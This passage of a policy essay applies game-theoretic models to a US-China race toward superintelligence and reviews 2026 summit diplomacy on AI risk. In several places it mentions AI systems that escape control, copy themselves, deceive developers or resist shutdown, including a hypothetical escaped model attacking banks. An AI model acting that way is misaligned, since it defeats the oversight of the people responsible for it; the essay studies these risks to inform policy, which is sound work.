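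A racer can also be mistaken about its rival's safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies two states deciding when to deploy AGI. Like Amodei, a state that expects its rival to be less careful has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium is the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between each system's probability of being safe. If the loss would be ten times the value of the prize, and a state thinks its own system is 75% likely to be safe and its rival's 60%, the premium is 1.5 times the value of the prize. The racers who fear a disaster most can therefore have the strongest motive to hurry. This is an exception to the rule that underestimating danger makes a race worse, because a state that sees only part of the risk also sees only part of the premium.

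Underestimating the danger, even slightly, can also remove the chance of mutual restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms know how dangerous it is to get ahead of that research. If the danger is low, they can only race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, racing at full speed is no longer stable. For one set of values in the paper, the boundaries between these levels are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. If the true rate is a constant 0.6, the firms could agree to pace themselves. But if both perceive only 80% of it, they see 0.48, just below the lower boundary, and race.

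Little research has examined states that hold different beliefs about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* assumes that the cost of losing control is objective and known to both countries, and leaves unequal beliefs about it to future work. It also suggests modelling the contests within each country, such as a ruling party's need to win the next election.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that mistaken beliefs only partly explain recklessness. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and each unsafe choice raised their own risk of a setback. Appetite for risk alone did not explain how often they chose the unsafe option; their early choices, responses to the opponent and fear of falling behind also mattered. The setback threatened only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is a loose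 analogy for a disaster that both countries would share. But if people cut corners because they are behind, correcting a government's estimate of the danger may not be enough to make it slow down.

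## Would recognising the danger stop states from racing?

Altman and Amodei believe the warnings about AI but keep building it, so convincing governments of the danger might not stop them from racing either. A state that recognises the danger might still race, depending mainly on what it expects its rival to do and how bad it thinks losing the race would be compared with an AI catastrophe.

### A game with two states

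Suppose two states each choose whether to race or pause. If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it wins and gets a payoff of 1, while the other gets 0. If both pause, or both race and nothing goes wrong, they tie and get 0.5 each. But if either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Because states act on what they believe, p is the probability a state perceives, accurate or not.

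| A state's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0 |
| It races | 1 − p | (1 − p)/2 |

When p is below 0.5, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At p = 0.2, for example, a state that races instead of pausing gets 0.8 rather than 0.5 if its rival pauses, and 0.4 rather than 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and expect 0.4, although each would get 0.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

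When p is above 0.5, a state whose rival pauses does best to pause too. At p = 0.7, for example, racing alone is worth only 0.3. Mutual pause is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, because a state that pauses while its rival races still gets 0. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes a pause possible but not certain. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

Now suppose one state perceives a risk of 0.2 and the other a risk of 0.7. The sceptical state races whatever its rival does. The worried state can therefore get 0.15 by racing or 0 by pausing, so it races too, even though it thinks the race will probably end in catastrophe. It would race even at p = 0.99, because racing would still get it 0.005 rather than 0. The outcome can change only if the sceptical state's estimate rises above 0.5.

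Vance reasoned in much the same way when Douthat asked him about a pause. But the game pushes the worried state towards racing by assuming that defeat is as bad as catastrophe and that the danger is the same whether one state races or both do.

### How a lead changes the answer

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* drops both assumptions. In its model, pausing means taking full precautions, and a country that pauses can still win. The 15% risk of catastrophe arises only if a racing country wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. Low enmity in the 2013 model has a similar effect to a high C. For a racer with an enmity of 0.1, the drop from defeat to disaster is nine times the drop from victory to defeat.

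Each country has two thresholds. Let q be the chance that its rival would win if both made the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the result of the race is. A country whose rival pauses will pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it will still pause if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

Both thresholds rise with q, so the weaker country must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. Combining the two countries' thresholds produces four "strategic worlds". The table shows the values of C for each one when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

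| Leader's lead in capability | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

When the countries are level, a mutual pause can hold only if the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the pause also depends on each country trusting the other to pause. Above that, each country would pause whatever the other did, because it might still win and its own victory would be safe.

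A large lead makes it easier for the leader to act on its fears. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's effective capability, so a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can pause and remain the favourite. It pauses once C passes 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between those values the race continues, but the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race, because the careful leader usually wins.

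A mutual pause is also easier to sustain if the prize (W) is smaller or the race is less predictable (higher σ). When the countries are level, reducing W to 0.7 or doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the minimum C for a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The paper gives both countries the same C, but each country's threshold depends only on its own view, so the formulas also work when their beliefs differ. If the countries are level and have Cs of 1 and 5, both race, as in the simpler game. The more worried country would hold back alone only if its C were above 8.9.

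*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* also argues that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more realistic. Much of its evidence about governments, such as Biden's executive order and the founding of the AI safety institutes, dates from before Trump's return to office. Public concern may well have kept rising, but the US government's concern did not rise steadily with it.

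### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan reaches a gloomier result by looking at a later moment, when two states can already deploy AGI and each must decide whether to go first. Going first costs an investment, I. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the first state gets a prize worth V. If it isn't, both states lose D. When the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

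- Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Going second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that the investment is 1, the prize is 4, the system is 75% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by 10. The expected payoff is −0.5 for going first and −2.5 for going second. A rational state therefore deploys the system, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed one. If a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by 20 instead, the expected payoffs fall to −3 and −5, but going first is still better by 2.

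Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from about 1.3 to 4.7, and doubling the harm from a catastrophe extends it to 8. Greater danger therefore makes states deploy against their own interests in more cases. The saviour premium, which also grows with the harm from a catastrophe, makes them deploy even sooner. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, won't stop the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

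What the states learn from a warning makes some difference. If they discover that a system is only 50% likely to be safe, instead of 75%, they wait until the prize is worth 2 instead of 1.3. But they wait longer because the prize is less certain, and the harm from a catastrophe still doesn't affect their decision.

This result holds even if a state sees catastrophe as worse than defeat. In the example, defeat is valued at 0 and catastrophe at −10. But it requires that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the state holds back. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows why this condition matters. A state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't launch one either, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Greater danger from AI would also be a stronger deterrent if the rival were willing to wait.

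*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the earlier choice of whether to speed up. It assumes that both countries view the risks and benefits the same way. If they think the downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Tan accepts that a large enough danger can support cooperation before a race begins, but argues that it no longer does once the race is under way.

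The answer therefore depends partly on how far the real race has gone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China probably isn't trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that Washington wouldn't have repeatedly loosened chip controls if it were determined to win. If that is right, the two states can still choose whether to race. Amodei and others who say that a race is already on may make Beijing more likely to start one.

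Even a race under way can slow down if the racers can respond to each other. Tan's game ends when somebody deploys, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model each firm can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, and the threat of a future race gives both a reason to hold back now. Still, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as development can.

### The Manhattan trap

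Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They take two assumptions that people who want America to win usually make and, without trying to prove them, ask what follows from them. One is that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, know about that advantage and care above all about their own survival.

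Racing raises the risk of war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack the project building it before it was finished. A racing state could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then those rivals wouldn't be racing. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres and electricity required would make that hard. Or a rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

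The risk of losing control grows too. A system that could defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its own makers if it escaped. It would also have to improve very quickly to give one country a decisive lead, since rivals could catch up if progress were slow. Fast progress leaves researchers little time to replace control methods that worked on weaker systems but may fail on stronger ones.

Winning the race could also destroy what the winner meant to protect. Whoever controlled the system would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, which would make a coup much easier. In the two-state game, if this lowers the value of winning from 1 to 0.8, a mutual pause can hold when the perceived risk is above 0.375 rather than 0.5.

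Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but overstates its strength. Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough for both states to prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. For a pause to hold, each state must also prefer it to racing alone and winning. In the two-state game, even with a 10% risk, which is far from negligible, racing alone is worth 0.9 and a pause only 0.5. The payoffs of 10 and 2 assume that the danger is large enough,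 which is the point in dispute.

Part of the argument against racing applies even to a government that discounts misalignment, because it may still fear that a nuclear-armed rival will attack its data centres. But spreading awareness of what superintelligence could do could also make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of losing control, but are also less likely to start a war over a rival's project.

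### Is defeat as bad as losing control?

Katzke and Futerman show how racing can be rational despite a danger to all of humanity. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will choose the 10% risk.

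If China's system also had a 10% chance of escaping, holding back would be the safer choice for American leaders who consider Chinese dominance less than about 44% as bad as losing control. The true figure would be lower because the example leaves out anything the United States would gain from winning.

Officials have disagreed about such comparisons before. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. History mostly supports Compton's ranking, since beaten countries usually surrender, as Denmark did within hours of the German invasion in 1940 and Japan did in 1945.

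But the leaders who decide whether to race often have more to lose from defeat than their people do. Amodei has written of using AI to bring about an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. This may sound to an American like a peaceful victory, but it would mean the end of the Chinese Communist Party. The party's leaders might therefore see little difference between losing power to Washington and losing it to an AI. They would have less reason to hold back than ordinary Chinese citizens, who could expect to survive an American victory.

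It seems to follow that states will race less if they see defeat as better than catastrophe, but that isn't always true. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying how people use them, model two powers that have already agreed to restrain AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. The agreement is stable as long as

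U × (1 − d) × w < 1,

where U is the value of winning, d is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first power to cheat wins the race. If U is 1.5 and d is 10%, cheating pays only when w is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that a good verification system could detect cheating early enough to keep w below that. If winning is worth 2, however, the limit drops to 56%.

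Aarne and Petrie criticise their own assumption that defeat and catastrophe are equally bad. They think states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this could make cheating more tempting. A state that breaks the agreement may lose the race that follows, so it has less to fear if defeat is better than catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, cheating is the better choice once w is above 68%.

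The effect depends on why a state prefers defeat to catastrophe. If its officials decide catastrophe is worse than they had thought, cheating becomes less attractive. With defeat still worth 0 and catastrophe worth −2, w would have to be above 89% for cheating to be worthwhile. Warnings about misalignment are therefore more useful for protecting an agreement than assurances that life under a rival would be tolerable.

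*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, finds that how bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect whether a mutual pause can hold, because in its model a state that races alone is certain to win. The risk of catastrophe needed for a pause to hold therefore depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is, both measured from a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a pause can hold at any risk above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, a pause can hold at any risk above 1%. The two-state game needs a risk of 50% because in that game, relative to a pause, catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

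These low thresholds are a good reason to doubt that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. But the post's main evidence that the thresholds have been met is what the heads of AI companies say about the risk, and those executives can't sign a treaty between the United States and China. An official who puts the risk at 1% and considers catastrophe only nine times as bad as winning is good would still race.

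When a rival is already racing, a worried state will hold back only if it believes both that defeat is better than catastrophe and that its own restraint makes catastrophe less likely. The worried state described earlier expects a 70% chance of catastrophe if both states race. Suppose it thinks the chance would be 60% if only its rival raced, and that catastrophe is worth −2 and defeat 0. Pausing is then worth −1.2 and racing −1.25, so the state holds back, accepting that it may be beaten. If its own project added nothing to the danger, it would race however bad the catastrophe was, as in Tan's model.

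### What better awareness can change

Better awareness of the danger has the greatest effect before a race is fully under way, when both states come to see enough danger that neither wants to race alone. In the two-state game, this happens once both states' estimates of the danger pass 0.5. Raising one state's estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 has no effect if the other's stays at 0.2. Raising the lower estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't stop the race either, although it would probably make that state more careful about safety.

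A state with a comfortable lead is the main exception, because it can slow down without letting its rival win. The United States might be able to slow down out of fear of misalignment if American labs are far enough ahead. If China is behind, it would have to be much more frightened than the United States to do the same.

Warnings can also fail because they make the prize look bigger. Officials who hear that AI may soon be powerful enough to escape its makers also learn that it may soon be powerful enough to defeat their enemies. Suppose a briefing raises a state's estimate of the risk from 0.2 to 0.6, but also raises the value it places on winning from 1 to 1.5. A pause is still worth 0.5, while racing alone is now worth 0.6, so officials who understand the danger still want to race. To change their minds, the briefing would have to persuade them that the risk is above two in three, or that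 losing control is much worse than losing to China.

Awareness of the danger also does little once each state is convinced that the other is about to deploy. Changing how the prize is divided works better at that point. In the earlier example from Tan's model, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would make both states wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. Without such a guarantee, two governments that both fear catastrophe may still race, because each will pause only if it expects the other to pause too.

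## Does each side believe that the other takes the danger seriously?

A government that fears an AI catastrophe may expect its rival to pause only if it thinks the rival is afraid too. It may also take the rival's warnings for a trick to slow it down. American and Chinese leaders met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to keep talking about AI, but officials on each side continued to give the other side reasons to doubt that they took the danger seriously.

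### Why a state cares what its rival believes

In the two-state game, suppose a state perceives a risk of catastrophe p and thinks its rival will pause with probability b. Pausing is worth 0.5b to it, and racing is worth (1 − p)(1 + b)/2. Pausing is therefore the better choice when

b > (1 − p)/p.

At p = 0.7, the state should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than about 43% likely to pause.

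Now suppose both states perceive a risk of 0.7, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other is worried. An unworried rival would certainly race. A worried one might race too, out of mistrust, so each state gives a worried rival a 70% chance of pausing. Each therefore sees a 42% chance that its rival will pause, which is just below the threshold for pausing itself, and both race. Each can then expect a payoff of 0.15, instead of the 0.5 it would get if both paused. If each were 70% sure that the other was worried, both would pause.

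A warning from a rival should make a state more confident that the rival is worried, but only if an unworried rival would be less likely to issue one. Suppose a state starts out 40% sure that its rival is worried, and a worried rival would certainly issue a warning. If an unworried rival would do so half the time, hearing the warning raises the state's confidence to 57%. If an unworried rival would do so one time in ten, confidence rises to 87%. If it would always do so, because warnings are easy to issue and might slow a competitor down, confidence stays at 40%.

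Even a real sacrifice can fail to persuade a suspicious rival. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, who became a senior manager of that programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. Moscow had other motives too, but the treaty provided for no inspections that could have shown it that the Americans had stopped.

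### Before the Washington summit

The Biden administration and the Chinese government held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the trip as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and as the start of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about "AI-related risks" among the results of the year's first two summits. That phrase could cover terrorists using chatbots, accidents or a model escaping human control.

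Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in later talks on AI, was more worried about losing the race. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). That month he also said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

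None of these remarks is about misuse, accidents or loss of control. In the last one, Bessent predicts what China will do, and he could be right without knowing what China's leaders believe. They might refuse to pause because they think the danger is small, or because they expect Washington to race. Bessent gave them good reason to expect that. A Chinese official who heard him say that nothing else would matter if America lost could reasonably conclude that no warning would make Washington stop.

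Around the start of September, the Chinese state broadcaster expressed the opposite suspicion when it demanded that both sides separate real threats from technological competition. The demand was about American motives, and it didn't identify a danger either. Asking for proof that rules would bind American companies amounted to asking for a costly signal.

On 20 September, four days before the summit, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent told reporters that he wanted a shared vision of "common goals and common threats" (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*).

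The proposal defined an incident by how much harm it does, so it could cover an escaped model as well as a criminal's attack. The American side was probably thinking mostly of misuse. Its agenda in August had focused on keeping powerful models from non-state actors, and Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington may have wanted to stop Beijing from trading safety promises for chips. But the controls are China's main evidence that America cares more about its lead than about safety, and the two sides could not discuss them.

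### The two accounts of the Washington summit

*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post Trump made hours before he met Xi on 24 September. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." The post ended by naming the Department of Justice as America's guardrail. The department prosecutes people and companies, so it is a guardrail mainly against misuse.

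The post is one of the few direct statements by either leader about the other's view of AI. Trump was partly right, since China's Foreign Ministry had rejected a slowdown ten days earlier. But that same day Xi said the two countries had the responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. If Trump sincerely believed China was content with things as they were, he had no reason to think Xi would want limits.

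Stan also quotes the Chinese readout, the official summary of the meeting. In it, Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He added that AI must stay under human control, but he didn't propose joint action against loss of control. He also wanted the countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls.

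According to the same readout, Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity", which is much graver than anything in his post. But the quotation is weak evidence of what Trump thinks, because the White House had not published its own readout by the following morning and Chinese officials had an interest in showing that the two presidents agreed.

The two governments' lists of results were almost identical. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still used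 the term "AI".

Neither list named a particular danger or defined what counts as an incident, so the channel could deal with misuse, accidents or loss of control, depending on what officials decide to report. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue could not "drift toward global governance".

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Even governments that distrust each other could find an incident channel useful, and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for one.

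### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

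These plans came closer to addressing loss of control than Bessent's earlier remarks did. A government reporting on its own country's models is more likely to be reporting an accident or an escape than a foreign crime. Still, "human judgment" could refer to decisions about nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi had already agreed to leave to humans. Testing before release would also miss dangers from models still used only internally, like those behind the July attacks.

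*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the speech did not commit the United States to slowing down. Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the United States and China.

EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. The second gap is more serious, because an alert is useful only if the other side believes it. Suppose an American model escapes and starts attacking Chinese banks, and Washington calls Beijing to explain that nobody ordered the attack. A government that had planned the attack would say the same thing, so Beijing would need evidence, such as the model's activity records. But the company might consider those records a trade secret, and the Pentagon might consider them a military secret.

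Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His request covers loss of control, and "safety risks" is broad enough to include accidents and misuse. Xinhua's account includes Trump's remarks on bilateral relations and Taiwan, but none on AI.

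BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a stronger account, in which the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. But Xinhua mentions no such agreement, although China had been quick to publicise the AI deal in September, so the phrase probably describes a shared wish at most. Neither account specifies whether the guardrails would be for misuse, accidents or loss of control.

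Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new AI dialogue, but Xinhua reported no round of the dialogue there. The leaders had only about an hour, and Ng says the agenda also included Iran and farm exports. They may return to AI at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump also opposed global rules for AI at the Shenzhen summit (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), and his government had tightened restrictions on AI chips shortly before he arrived. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the main threats to better relations.

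### Do slowdown proposals protect an American lead?

Chinese officials suspect that Americans who want to slow AI down are trying to stay ahead of China. The suspicion has some basis, because American officials wanted a lead in chips long before they said much about losing control of AI. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month, before ChatGPT was released, the Commerce Department restricted sales of the best AI chips to China.

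Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and both countries halve their speed. Chinese labs then need twelve months to reach the American labs' current level, so the lead doubles in time. If both countries instead must stop at the same level of capability, the Chinese labs catch up. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress therefore favours the leader more than the fixed limits that Altman and Brockman proposed, at least if China joined.

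Sedensky reports that Trump, who fears the reverse, resisted calls to slow down because he thought this would help China catch up. Each government is judging a slowdown by the version that would hurt it most. China would catch up if only American labs slowed down, while Beijing has more reason to worry about a slowdown that binds both countries as export controls continue to limit its supply of chips.

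Amodei's request for strict chip controls could be meant to help the US dominate China or to give American labs time for safety research without being overtaken. He gives both reasons, and Chinese officials can't tell from the policy alone which is his real one.

The best evidence against the Chinese suspicion is that the US government has opposed a slowdown. If Washington were using fear of AI to hold China back, Trump would hardly have called that fear a hoax. The government has also sometimes loosened the chip controls for commercial reasons. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip in return for 25%.

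The lab leaders' early warnings and their pauses in training are also evidence against the suspicion. But a Chinese official has little reason to distinguish Amodei from his government when both want to keep the best chips from China. Even an official who fully believes the warnings about misalignment could still see the plan as a way to make China bear most of the burden.

### Is Chinese safety language only diplomacy?

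Many Americans suspect that China talks about AI safety to gain influence. Xi had diplomatic reasons for his July speech on losing control of AI, and when he raised the subject again in Washington, he also appealed for the two countries to stop guarding against each other. It is easy to say that AI should stay "under human control", and Xi did so in July, September and November without announcing a limit on any Chinese lab.

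Chinese companies often publish open-weight models, which is further evidence for the suspicion. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model, and nobody can later recall it or switch off every copy. DeepSeek released R1 this way in January 2025, and Alibaba has done the same with many of its Qwen models. A government that was very afraid of losing control would think hard before allowing this.

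Open-weight releases are poor evidence that China is less sincere than the United States. Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. The best Chinese open models have also been some months behind the strongest American systems, so Beijing could sincerely think that they are not yet dangerous.

The releases also count against the idea that China talks about safety to hide a race to build superintelligence. A lab that expected a decisive lead would want to keep its best work secret, whereas releasing an open-weight model lets American competitors study it. Chinese companies have a simpler motive for openness, which is to win users abroad who might otherwise pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

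Some Chinese safety language is aimed at people outside diplomacy. The 2025 safety framework called for keeping AI under human control before Xi did, and Sheehan and Singer think it was written mainly for a domestic audience. A diplomatic slogan could first appear in a technical standard, but that would be unusual.

A message can also be both sincere and useful. Xi has a real interest in preventing an AI that the Communist Party can't control and in looking more responsible than Trump. The Washington and Shenzhen meetings did little to show which matters more to him, because nobody asked him to give up anything specific. If Trump had proposed that both countries require tests of whether models resist shutdown, Xi's answer would have been better evidence of his priorities than any of his speeches.

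### What agreement among experts shows

Some researchers have tried to answer these doubts by pointing out that experts in both countries are worried. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Wasil and Durgin compiled public statements by prominent technical and policy leaders in the United States and China, focusing on the most advanced forms of AI, such as AGI. They found people in both countries concerned about AGI, AI that rapidly improves itself and systems that escape human control. They also found early efforts to cooperate on safety standards.

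Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that they used only public sources. Their method also can't show whether most experts shared these fears or only a small minority did, because people who think a danger is trivial seldom make speeches about it. The study predates Trump's return to office and the attacks by AI agents in July 2026, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Scientists from the two countries have also signed statements together. In March 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao were among the experts who met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy itself without permission, seek power or deceive its developers. Unlike the official texts of the 2026 summits, the list dealt directly with misalignment.

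Agreement of this kind is useful to diplomats because it shows that Chinese and American specialists can describe the same danger in the same words, and that each government has people who could draft and check a technical agreement. It also makes ignorance a less likely explanation when a government fails to act. An American official who knows that a worried scientist has briefed the Politburo should be somewhat more confident that China's leaders have heard the warning.

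An expert's warning is much weaker evidence that the country's leaders believe it. In September 2026, a Chinese analyst could have read Amodei, Altman and hundreds of lab employees and concluded that the United States was deeply afraid of misalignment, in the same week that its president called the danger a hoax. An American who infers Xi's beliefs from Yao's would make the same mistake. Suspicious officials can also easily dismiss the other country's experts. Officials in Washington can call a Chinese scientist a mouthpiece for the state, and officials in Beijing can call Amodei a salesman.

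Expert agreement can eventually influence leaders, as it did with missile defence in the Cold War. Many American scientists thought missile defences would worsen the arms race because each side would build more missiles to get through them. They spent years explaining this to Soviet colleagues, partly at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, he rejected it and defended missile defence as a way to save lives. Five years later, the two countries signed a treaty strictly limiting missile defences. Each could check the other's compliance by photographing its radars and launchers from space, but satellite photographs can't show what a company is training inside a data centre.

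## What strategy makes sense if states do not see the danger, or discount it?

A briefing can change the mind of an official who has never considered misalignment. It does much less for one who has heard the warning and thinks it exaggerated, and even less for one who already fears misalignment but expects the rival to keep racing. Anyone who wants a state to slow down therefore has to work out which kind of official they face.

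### Briefing officials who have not considered the danger

Many officials assume that engineers write an AI model's behaviour line by line, as they do with ordinary software. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that British legislators were very surprised to hear that no engineer had programmed models to deceive their users or resist shutdown. She leads parliamentary work at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

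Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to legislators and the rest to their staff. ControlAI asked legislators to support a statement that cites the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. MPs and staff who saw it early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 legislators had signed by February, and in July Fortune (2026) reported more than 125.

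*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment, credits about three full-time policy advisers with 125 signatures from parliamentarians in sixteen months, two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill. It estimates that more than 10,000 emails from the public produced only five to ten signatures. The first signatures were the hardest to get, but after 40 or 50, support spread faster because signatories introduced their colleagues.

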